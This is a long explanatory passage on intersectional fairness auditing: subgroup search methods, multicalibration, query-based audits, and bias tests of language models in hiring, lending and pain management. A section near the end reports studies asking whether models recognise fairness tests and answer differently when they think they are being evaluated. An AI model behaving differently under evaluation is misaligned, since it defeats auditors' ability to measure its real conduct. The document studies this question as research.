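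Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule in some fixed set, without assuming that any rule in the set is perfect. Weak agnostic learning is less demanding. If some rule in the set beats a coin toss, with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the algorithm must find one that also beats a coin toss, with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

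Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning when a system selects half of everyone. Their imaginary population of four equal groups, in which the classifier selects only Black men and white women, shows why. Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 points below average, so their score is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Now suppose someone predicts that the classifier rejects Black women and selects everyone else. This is wrong only for white men, so it is right 75% of the time. For any group with a below-average selection rate, a prediction of this kind has

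accuracy = 50% + 2 × score

A group with a high score can therefore be turned into a prediction that beats a coin toss, and such a prediction can be turned into a group with a score above zero. This means a fast algorithm for finding one is also a fast algorithm for finding the other.

Agnostic learning is computationally hard even for simple sets of rules, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem on every dataset in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kearns and colleagues show this for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes and for groups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes passes a cut-off.

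However, these proofs concern the worst possible data, and methods such as logistic regression and neural networks often find good rules for problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can learn to predict a system's decisions from the protected attributes in a dataset can also audit the system on that dataset.

### The Communities and Crime experiment

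Kearns and colleagues tested this approach on Communities and Crime, a dataset with 122 features for each of 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict whether a community was among the roughly 30% with the most violent crime. They treated 18 features as protected, including the share of residents in each racial group, the average incomes of different racial groups and the racial make-up of the police force. These features are all measured on a scale, so they can define an enormous number of groups.

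They set up a repeated game between two programs, a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier on all 122 features.
2. The auditor uses linear regression on the 18 protected attributes to look for the group with the largest size-weighted gap in false positive rates. A false positive here is a lower-crime community labelled as high-crime.
3. If the group's score is above a chosen limit, the learner adds a penalty for that group and trains again.
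4. After thousands of rounds, the final system makes each prediction with a classifier picked at random from all the rounds.

Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues could choose from a range of systems, from one with 12% error and an unfairness score of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no unfairness that the auditor could find. Always predicting lower crime would give an error of about 30%. A score of 0.025 can reflect a serious disparity, such as a false positive rate 25 percentage points above or below the average for a group whose lower-crime communities make up 10% of the data.

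The experiment shows that the search is practical, but it is weak evidence that the resulting systems are fair. Kearns and colleagues used the same 1,994 records to train the classifiers, search for groups and report the results. Each record also describes a community, so the groups are sets of places rather than people who share protected attributes.

### Why a failed search does not certify fairness

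A search may find nothing because its method could not find the worst group. Linear regression can fail even on the employer's small table. With separate effects for race and sex, it predicts selection rates of 52% for white men, 46% for white women, 43% for Black men and 37% for Black women. An auditor who flags everyone with a prediction below the overall rate of 47% gets the group "everyone except white men", which has a score of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Black women have a higher score, 0.017, but the search does not return them as a separate group.

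In the imaginary population with four equal groups, the same regression finds no effect of race or sex, so it flags nobody. Adding an interaction between race and sex would solve the problem in both cases. With 18 attributes, however, there are 153 pairs and 816 sets of three that might interact.

An exact search avoids this problem. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, use a general-purpose solver that treats each possible condition, such as "female" or "over 50", as a switch that is on or off. The solver can rule out whole families of groups without checking each one. For instance, once it has found Black women's score of 0.017, it can skip any group with less than 3.2% of the applicants, along with every smaller group inside it, because such a group would score below 0.017 even if the employer had selected everyone in it.

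Němeček and colleagues compared their solver with GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues, on samples of 50,000 people from five sets of California census data. They looked for disparities in recorded outcomes rather than in a system's decisions. When both methods searched groups defined by weighted sums, the solver consistently found groups with notably higher disparity scores, even when limited to five minutes. GerryFair could therefore report that a system meets a fairness limit when the disparity for a group it missed exceeds that limit.

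The solver did not finish the search over weighted sums within its time limit of nearly three hours, so even worse groups may exist. For ordinary combinations of attribute values, it proved that it had found the worst group. One of the full datasets has 12 protected attributes and about 56 million such combinations.

A group with a high score shows that a disparity exists in the data, whichever search method found it. When a search finds no such group, the auditor can rule one out only if the search was complete, and then only for the recorded attributes, the types of group searched and the measure used.

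### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček and colleagues also use a measure called maximum subgroup discrepancy, which is easier to explain than a covariance. For each group, the auditor subtracts the group's share of the rejected people from its share of the selected people and ignores the sign. The largest difference is the score for the whole system.

Black women are 30 of the 470 people the employer selected (6.4%) and 70 of the 530 it rejected (13.2%), a difference of 6.8 points. The auditor can get the same figure by dividing the size-weighted score by the product of the overall selection and rejection rates, which gives 0.017 ÷ (0.47 × 0.53) = 0.068. Němeček and colleagues prove that this relationship always holds. The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is worst on both measures, and both give little weight to small groups.

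The two scores are on different scales, so an auditor should not apply the same limit to both. A size-weighted limit of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.04 if a system selects 50% of people, but to about 0.11 if it selects 10%.

### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

For systems that predict probabilities, the auditor can search for groups whose predictions are too high or too low. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration for this purpose in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a given collection. For example, among members of a group who receive a prediction of 60%, the share who have the outcome must be within a small tolerance α of 60%. The guarantee covers only groups above a chosen minimum size.

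Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration, requiring only that each group's average prediction be close to the share of the group with the outcome. Suppose a lender gives 100 women over 50 a 40% chance of repaying and another 100 an 80% chance, and 60 women in each set repay. The average prediction and the repayment rate are both 60%, so the lender satisfies multiaccuracy for women over 50. But it violates multicalibration, because its predictions are 20 points too low for the first set and 20 points too high for the second. Gohar and Cheng note that multiaccuracy takes less computation, because the auditor doesn't have to check each predicted value separately.

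The groups on the list can depend on any recorded information, not only protected attributes. This matters because a lender could make calibrated predictions for a poor community by giving every member the community's average chance of repaying, which would hurt the members most likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if those members form a group on the list.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal false positive rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. They imagine a forecast made a year ahead for ten winter days in each of two cities, with an 80% chance of rain each day in one and 20% in the other. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but dry days in the first city had been given a much higher chance of rain than dry days in the second, because nobody could have told in advance which days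 would be dry.

This argument holds only if the recorded outcomes are fair, as rainfall records are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data and that preferential treatment may sometimes be appropriate.

### The audit-and-correct loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also describe how to make any existing predictor multicalibrated. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

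1. The auditor rounds the predictions to a limited set of values, such as multiples of 10%.
2. For each group and each predicted value, the auditor compares the prediction with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. If the difference for some group and value is larger than α, the auditor moves those people's predictions to the observed share.
4. The auditor returns to step 2, because groups overlap and correcting one can upset another. The loop ends when no difference is larger than α.

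Suppose a lender predicts that each of its 400 borrowers has a 60% chance of repaying. In fact, 60 of the 100 white men repay, as do 70 of the 100 white women, 60 of the 100 Black men and 90 of the 100 Black women. The auditor's list of groups contains only women, men, Black borrowers and white borrowers.

| Round | Borrowers whose predictions are wrong | Number | Share who repaid | New prediction |
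|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women with a prediction of 60% | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Black borrowers with a prediction of 80% | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | White borrowers with a prediction of 80% | 100 | 70% | 70% |

After three rounds, the predictions happen to match the repayment rates of all four combinations of race and sex, although none of them was on the list. But if 40 white men, 80 white women, 80 Black men and 40 Black women had repaid, every group on the list would have had a repayment rate of 60%, and the auditor would have found nothing to correct. To detect differences that cancel out like this, the auditor has to put the combinations on the list.

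The lender must apply the corrections in the same order to new borrowers. If a new borrower is a Black woman with an initial prediction of 60%, the corrections raise her prediction to 80% and then to 90%, but if the lender applied the second correction first, it would end at 80%. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing the corrections as an ordered list for this reason.

Each correction also makes the predictions more accurate by lowering the total squared error. The reduction equals the number of people times the square of the change. It is 8 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, so the total falls from 88 to 78. Since the total cannot fall below zero, the loop has to end. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) connects this to boosting, a standard technique that builds an accurate model by repeatedly adding simple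 ones.

Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy little or not at all, unlike equalizing false positive rates in the Communities and Crime experiment. But step 2 is slow when the list of groups is long, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making a predictor multicalibrated is as hard as weak agnostic learning in the worst case. Multicalibration also requires a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent result that the number of records needed grows roughly with the cube of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε takes about eight times as many records.

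### When the correction improves on ordinary training

The correction needs data that could otherwise be used to train the model, so it may not be worthwhile. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested it on models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They ran 40,000 experiments across 8 datasets and 10 models, according to their summary slides. For a fair comparison, they also trained the uncorrected models on the records that the correction would have set aside.

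Correcting calibration group by group helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. Models that were well calibrated overall gained little, because they tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. Simpler methods that calibrate the predictions for everyone together sometimes helped as much. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark results in which one such method, isotonic regression, gave better multicalibration than holding back data for a group-by-group correction.

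*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports results more favourable to the correction. The uncorrected model had a higher error than the corrected ones in every dataset but one, where its error was already low and there was little to improve. A developer should therefore measure calibration within groups on separate data before deciding whether a correction is worth the records it uses.

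Companies with very large systems face other obstacles. LSE's *Beyond average* reports that older methods required engineers to define every group by hand, and that the definitions changed with laws and policies. These methods also needed more computing as the number of groups grew, and a correction could make the model worse overall. *MCGrad* (2025) introduces a method designed to avoid these problems. The method trains a series of small decision trees and includes the original model's prediction among their inputs. A tree can then isolate a group such as older users in one country with predictions near 60%, without an engineer having to define it.

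### Scan methods and slice-finding tools

Zhang and Neill's 2016 bias scan searches for the group whose outcomes differ most from a model's predicted probabilities. It considers one attribute at a time, holding the others fixed, and chooses the set of values that gives the strongest evidence of a difference. The set can include several values of one attribute, so the scan might find a group such as "Black or Hispanic people under 25". The scan goes through the attributes repeatedly until the evidence stops improving, then starts again from other random groups, though it can still miss the group that differs most.

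Kearns and colleagues object that searching all possible groups creates a severe multiple testing problem and a risk of overfitting. Zhang and Neill address part of this by simulating many sets of outcomes that follow the model's predictions exactly. They run the whole scan on each set to see how strong the evidence of bias looks when the model has none. Because the simulations account for the search, they can show whether the group the scan selects is statistically significant. However, they do not correct the size of that group's gap, which is probably exaggerated because the scan chose the most extreme group.

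Boxer, McFowland and Neill adapted the scan to compare people with and without a protected attribute. Their conditional bias scan looks for the subgroup in which, for example, Black defendants fare worst relative to similar white defendants. This scan suits an auditor who already suspects racial bias and wants to know where it is concentrated. The original scan is better for an auditor who does not know which attribute matters.

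Software engineers have developed similar tools to find the parts of a dataset, or slices, where a model makes the most mistakes. Slice Finder starts with single conditions, such as "over 50", and adds more conditions where it has not yet found a problem. SliceLine scores slices by both size and error, and rules out those that cannot reach the top of the list. DivExplorer examines every combination above a minimum size. These tools give short, readable descriptions, but because they were designed for debugging, an auditor has to restrict them to relevant attributes. Otherwise, the worst slice might be "applications with a missing postcode".

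| Method | Groups it can find | What it means to find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Weighted sums of attributes with a cut-off | Very little |
| Exact solver | Combinations of values, or weighted sums | No group of that type exceeds the limit in these data, if the search finished |
| Bias scan | Any set of values for each attribute | No significant bias found, though a worse group may exist |
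| DivExplorer | Combinations above a minimum size | No large gap in any combination of that size in these data |

### Auditing a system through queries

An outside auditor may have no file of decisions and only be able to send cases to the system and see the answers. The auditor can still compare selection rates by sending cases from each group. If two groups have rates near 50%, estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 770 cases from each. The auditor can also use the answers to build a copy of the model and audit the copy, but companies may object because the auditor could end up with their product.

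In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (September 2026), Ajarra and Basu proposed a method that reveals less about the model. The auditor sends one person from each group at a time, and the company returns only the differences between the decisions. For a Black woman and a white man, the answer is −1 if the model selects only him, 1 if it selects only her, and 0 if it selects both or neither, without revealing which.

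A bias probe is a function that predicts these differences. The auditor finds one as follows:

1. The auditor chooses the groups and a class of models that the company might be using. Each candidate model implies a probe.
2. The auditor draws one person from each group at random. If all the remaining probes predict the same differences, the auditor moves on without sending a query.
3. If they disagree, the auditor sends the query and discards every probe that gave the wrong answer.
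4. After a set number of draws, the auditor picks any remaining probe and uses it to estimate the gaps.

Ajarra and Basu prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the chosen probe is wrong for at most a share ε of such draws. A single difference can be wrong by at most 2, so this keeps each gap within 2ε of its true value. Leaving out constant factors, the number of draws required is

*n* = (*d* + ln(4/δ)) / ε

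where *d* measures the complexity of the set of probes. If *d* is 10, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, this is about 1,440. The auditor needs a query for only some of these draws. The number depends on a second measure of complexity, *s*, and is roughly 1.7 × *s* × (1 + ln(*n*/*s*)), or about 180 queries if *s* is 20. If *s* is very large or infinite, the method may need a query for every draw.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, German Credit and a student dataset. After 1,000 queries, its errors were generally much smaller than those of direct comparison or of copying the model, although copying had almost no error when it identified the model exactly. On COMPAS, the method had about half the error of an earlier query-based method by Yan and Zhang, but both errors were below 0.005 percentage points, so the difference has no practical importance.

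A dishonest company might change its answers to hide a gap. A second version of the method therefore sends several similar queries and uses the most common answer, which works if most answers are still right. In a test on COMPAS where the company attacked queries with 40% probability, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The error from copying the model rose from zero to 0.074, and the company hid the gap in 20% of runs.

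The guarantee assumes that the company's model is in the class the auditor chose, which an outsider may be unable to check. The method also cannot discover new groups, because the auditor must define them in advance and include someone from each in every query. That is easy for four combinations of race and sex, but for the 2,592 groups in the European example, each query would contain 2,592 people and each answer would contain more than three million differences. The probes can still show where a known gap is largest. On COMPAS, the racial disparity appeared larger among people with several previous arrests.

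### Confirming a group on fresh data

The most extreme group found in a search is often extreme partly by chance. Suppose a system decides 2,000 cases by coin toss, and the auditor has 20 yes-or-no attributes that are unrelated to the decisions. Combinations of three attributes give 9,120 groups of about 250 people each. The worst of these will typically have a selection rate about 12 percentage points from the average, and a p-value of about 0.0001 if the auditor tests it as though it were the only group.

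The gap for Black women among the employer's 1,000 applicants has the same p-value as the gap for the coin-toss group, but it is much stronger evidence. The auditor had a reason to test Black women before seeing the results, whereas the coin-toss group stood out only because its gap was the largest of 9,120.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who looks at the outcomes and then names a group that did better than predicted. The system may have underestimated the group's potential, or its members may have been lucky. Fresh data can help distinguish these explanations, because a new sample of the same group is unlikely to be lucky too.

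The simplest way to get fresh data is to divide the records at random before the search. The auditor searches one half, writes down the definition of the group and the direction of the gap, and then tests that group in the other half. The correction for multiple testing only has to cover the groups tested in the second half, however many the auditor searched in the first. If there are five, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01 for each. The second half also gives a less biased estimate of the gap's true size.

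Splitting the data makes small groups smaller. With 100 Black women in the data, an auditor can expect to detect a gap of about 14 points, but with 50 in each half, the gap has to be about 20 points. Testing the group on decisions made after the search is better, if the system has not changed, because the auditor can then search all the original records. Simultaneous bounds also avoid splitting the data, but only for groups on a list fixed in advance.

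Corrected systems also need fresh data. Němeček and colleagues trained classifiers to keep the worst size-weighted gap below a limit, usually 0.01. The classifiers met the limit almost exactly on the training data but exceeded it slightly on new data, mostly by less than half the limit. The multicalibration loop has a similar weakness, because each correction depends on earlier results from the same records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding random noise to the results, a technique borrowed from privacy research.

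### Judging whether the group is meaningful

A gap that reappears in fresh data can still be hard to interpret. A search based on weighted sums might return everyone for whom 0.4 × age + 3 × (born abroad) − 2 × (male) is above 19. Such a set could combine parts of several groups that the system treats badly for different reasons. Němeček and colleagues want to identify one disadvantaged group, not a mixture, so they mainly search for combinations of attribute values.

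Even a readable definition can be too precise. If a search returns "Black women aged 43 to 51 in the north of the city", the auditor should widen the age range and drop each condition in turn. If Black women over 40 have a similar gap wherever they live, that describes the problem better. If the gap disappears at 42 and 52, the age limits are probably accidental unless something about the system explains them. The auditor should make these changes before testing on fresh data, because making them afterwards would amount to another search.

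The auditor can then ask people in the group whether the description matches anything they have experienced. They may recognize a cause that is not in the data, such as a career break common among women in a particular age group. Gohar and Cheng recommend involving more of the people affected when choosing measures of fairness, instead of relying on computation alone.

A gap can matter even if the people it affects don't share an identity. Older applicants whose hand tremor lowers their score in a game used for hiring may not think of themselves as a group, but they would still lose jobs. If the gap is real but nobody identifies with the group as described, the auditor can report it as a fault in the system and look for the input that causes it.

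## Tests in which the auditor sets the attributes

An auditor who can send invented cases to a system can write one résumé, make copies that differ only in what they signal about race and sex, and compare the scores. Any difference in the scores must come from those signals or from random variation in the system's answers. The auditor does not have to wait until enough Black women apply.

Economists developed this method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a well-known field experiment in which fictitious résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Language models make such tests cheap enough to run tens of thousands of times. The method also works on credit models and other software that accepts typed-in cases, but it would be hard to use on pymetrics' hiring games, because someone would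 have to play them.

A name or an explicit label can signal race and sex, a birth year can signal age, and an award from a disability charity can signal disability. In a factorial design, the auditor uses every combination of these signals, so two values each for race, sex and age give eight versions of each résumé. The auditor also decides how many cases each group gets, so a combination that is rare among real applicants can have as many cases as any other.

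### How many trials an interaction needs

Suppose an auditor sends a system 2,000 independent cases for each of the four combinations of race and sex, and the system selects about half of them. The average effect of race is the mean of the two Black groups' selection rates minus the mean of the two white groups' rates. The interaction is the Black-white gap in selection rates among women minus the same gap among men.

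Each group's rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000), or 1.12 percentage points. The average effect uses half of each rate, while the interaction uses each rate in full:

average effect: √(4 × (1.12 ÷ 2)²) = 1.12 points

interaction: √(4 × 1.12²) = 2.24 points

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times the data, or 8,000 cases per group. For the same total number of cases, an interaction among three attributes has twice the standard error of an interaction between two.

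The auditor may not need the interaction at all. Suppose the system selects 46% of Black women and 50% of each other group.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of race | −2 | 1.12 |
| Average effect of sex | −2 | 1.12 |
| Interaction | −4 | 2.24 |
| Black women and white men | −4 | 1.58 |
| Black women and the other three groups | −4 | 1.29 |

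The first three differences are 1.8 standard errors from zero, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, but the last two are clearly significant. An auditor who wants to know whether Black women are at a disadvantage should therefore plan that comparison in advance. The interaction matters when the question is whether the effect of race depends on sex.

Using the same résumé for every group reduces the standard error further. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in name, and the model gave both profiles the same answer in 94% of pairs. The standard error of the racial gap was about 0.16 percentage points. It would have been 0.46 with the same number of unpaired cases and rates near 50%.

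Repeating a prompt does not produce independent cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, wrote six medical cases and ran each many times. When they treated the case as the unit of analysis, the smallest possible p-value was 0.031, which was too large to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons. They therefore relied mainly on 50 other cases from an existing dataset.

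### Studies from 2026

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile appeared under 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in sets of four.

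None of the 36 differences that Vohra and Ravikiran had planned to test was significant after correction for multiple testing. Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher than white applicants', with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. To check that the method could detect disparities, Vohra and Ravikiran planted some in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but the interval for a planted disparity of 0.10 included zero. The planned tests covered only four groups, too few to compare all eight combinations separately, so the study provides less evidence about interactions than about race.

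Young and Matthews compared every combination of gender and race, presenting each patient as a man or woman who was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. None of the 1,386 differences from white men was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. All the differences in estimated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was less precise. For 9 of 238 comparisons in the larger dataset, they could not rule out a 10-percentage-point difference in how often a model offered an opioid.

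When the correction was applied only within each configuration, six differences remained, all in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, looked for interactions directly. They invented 10,000 Indian people, each with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. Fourteen models answered 82 questionnaire items about each person, such as whether "this person is the life of the party". The researchers scored the answers on nine traits, including anxiety and extraversion, and tested the 738 pairs of attribute values shared by at least 50 people.

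In the 13 open models, an average of 3.0% of these pairs had a significant interaction. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most often in every model. The effects were small. A typical model assigned queer transgender people an anxiety score 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from the separate effects of the two labels.

Rahul and colleagues also found a fault in a common test for intersectional bias, which flags a combination of attributes if it is further from the average than either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects add up, Muslim women are 5 points away (√(3² + 4²)), so the test flags them even though the attributes don't interact. In simulated data with no interactions, this test, with the usual significance check, flagged an average of 66 of the 738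 pairs. Comparing each pair with the sum of its two separate effects flagged an average of 0.09 pairs. This second method was less reliable when the researchers rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, flagging at least one pair in 20% of datasets.

The random sample contained too few people to test 47 pairs of caste and class, so Rahul and colleagues made four versions of the same person, changing only those two labels. In 12 of the 13 open models, going from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class produced a larger interaction than two minor changes in age and class. Models attributed more conscientiousness and less extraversion to poor Dalits than expected from each label separately, so the interaction was not simply a penalty.

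Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on whether to call an applicant for a phone screen. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. The oldest model also favoured men, while most later ones favoured women. The researchers collected data for all four combinations of race and sex but reported the two attributes separately, so a racial gap near zero could hide opposite gaps among men and women.

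### Earlier studies

In an early large test, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. They combined each kind of decision with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. Claude was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to favour people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not analysed interactions between race, gender and age, although the design would have allowed it.

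*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10%. For each pair of groups, they ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

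| Groups compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

The counts show that race mattered more consistently among men than among women. They do not show the size of each gap.

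The clearest interaction is in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, Black men 0.30 lower and Black women 0.38 higher. If the separate effects of gender and race simply added together, Black women would score 0.08 points below white men (0.22 − 0.30). They scored 0.46 points above that prediction, so the interaction is larger than any of the three gaps.

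Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, but Black women scored 0.16 above white women. The average racial gap was only 0.07 points, so checking race alone would have missed nearly all of these differences. These gaps can matter for candidates near a cut-off. If an employer accepted scores of 80 or more, Black men's chance of passing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher.

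The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and that most scored Black men below white men.

### Why the findings disagree

Black men fared badly in both An and colleagues' study and Wilson and Caliskan's, but the results for Black women differed. They had the highest scores in the first study and often ranked below white women in the second. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko's *What's in a Name?* (not the name inference study of the same title) tested advice from GPT-4 and other models on matters such as buying a car, and found the worst outcomes for names associated with Black women.

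Gao and colleagues' results suggest that changes between generations of models explain some of the disagreement, but the task matters too. GPT-3.5 favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no to a short profile, and women when An and colleagues asked it to score a résumé. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two other résumé studies, both of a single version of ChatGPT. One found extensive race and gender bias, and the other found none.

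The wording of a job advertisement can also affect applicants' scores. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), coded exclusionary language lowered Black applicants' scores by 0.35 to 0.87 points more than other applicants', but men and women of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points. The researchers found no interaction between race and gender, and suggest that gender-coded wording might have produced one.

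An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding about Black women for one model or task also holds for another. A useful test covers the model, prompt and settings that the organization actually uses.

### What a name signals besides race and sex

Names also suggest class, age and nationality, and some are more familiar than others. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names, roughly matching the US population. White names did better in 85% of the race tests. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%.

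Neither version isolates race. The first mixes race with how familiar the names are, and the second includes white men's names such as Wilbert and Bennie, which probably suggest an older man. The first is closer to what a real employer would receive. An auditor can reduce the confusion by stating the same age and a similar home area on every résumé, or by varying age and home area as separate attributes.

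A single name can also create an apparent group difference. In Young and Matthews's study, the model Gemma 3 12B rated white men's pain slightly lower than that of all seven other groups. Nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men. The other groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above the second name, Todd Walsh.

Using more names reduces the error that comes from the choice of names. If selection rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, using five names leaves a standard error of 2 ÷ √5, or 0.9 points, in the group's rate, however many résumés the auditor sends. The auditor should also repeat the analysis, leaving out a different name each time.

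A copy of the résumé with no name is a useful addition to a test, but a poor substitute for comparing groups. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. An auditor who compared only Black names with the nameless copy might have mistaken a penalty applied to all the named résumés for a racial gap.

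Explicit labels avoid the ambiguity of names, but they can produce different results. Tamkin and colleagues found larger racial effects with labels than with names. Labels are also less realistic for résumés, so an auditor with enough resources should use both.

### Order, wording and random variation

The order of candidates can matter more than their identity. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman for a job and picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller advantage for the first candidate in a list. That advantage was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference could have been due to chance. Auditors can keep order from favouring any group by putting each group in every position equally often.

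Wording can change both the size and direction of an effect. When Rahul and colleagues reworded their prompts, the tendency to give queer transgender people lower anxiety ratings weakened or disappeared in most models. Tamkin and colleagues found more stable results across several prompt styles, though the bias was larger when the prompt used emotional language.

In a subset of résumés, Vohra and Ravikiran also found what at first looked like a large effect of wording, a 0.32-point drop in Black applicants' ratings relative to white applicants'. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the drop shrank to 0.01 points. An auditor who takes a sample from a balanced design has to check that the sample is still balanced.

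Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt. In Young and Matthews's first study, one model, Ministral 3 14B, changed its decision on strong opioids in 17% of pairs when the researchers repeated the same prompt with a new random seed, and in 19% when they also changed the patient's identity. Without the 17% figure, an auditor might have attributed the full 19% to race and sex.

### Models that recognise a test

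Four identical résumés under names of different races look like a fairness test, and a model may respond to them differently from ordinary applications. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked such candidates as equal every time. The models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not clear evidence that models hide their preferences. When asked what the hobby and neighbourhood sets were for, the models answered 89% of the time that they were a fairness or bias test. The experiment therefore could not show whether the models recognised a test or were responding sensibly to identical qualifications.

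Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other sets by giving the candidates applications of varying quality. They rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of these sets, models identified a fairness test 2% of the time. With multiple-choice answers, the figure rose to 70%. However, it was 74% for sets with no racial contrast, which suggests that the options had prompted the answer.

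### From invented cases to real decisions

A test that changes only a name measures how the system responds to the name. Real applicants also differ in their schools, work histories and writing, partly because of past discrimination. A system can therefore treat every name equally and still select groups at different rates. Pymetrics' models did not use names, but they selected groups at different rates for some jobs. If an employer removes names before screening, the system's response to names will not affect applicants.

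The invented population can also differ from the real one. Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently to get enough people in each group, so their 3.0% figure does not measure how many real people an interaction affects. An auditor can weight the results by the real sizes of the groups, but this does not correct for differences in how a model handles short invented profiles and long, untidy applications. People may also follow a model's recommendations more for some groups than for others.

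The cases should be borderline enough for identity to make a difference. In Young and Matthews's larger dataset, 9 of 17 configurations offered an opioid in at least 95% of answers about white men, so a bias in favour of another group would have been nearly invisible in those configurations. An auditor can avoid this by running a small pilot and choosing cases with selection rates near 50%.

### What reduced the gaps

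Tamkin and colleagues added instructions to the prompt. In two of the most effective, they told Claude that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details included because of a technical quirk. These instructions cut the average difference in log-odds to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance of approval to about 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals, so Claude had not begun giving everyone the same answer. The result covers each attribute separately and does not show whether gaps for combinations of attributes also shrank.

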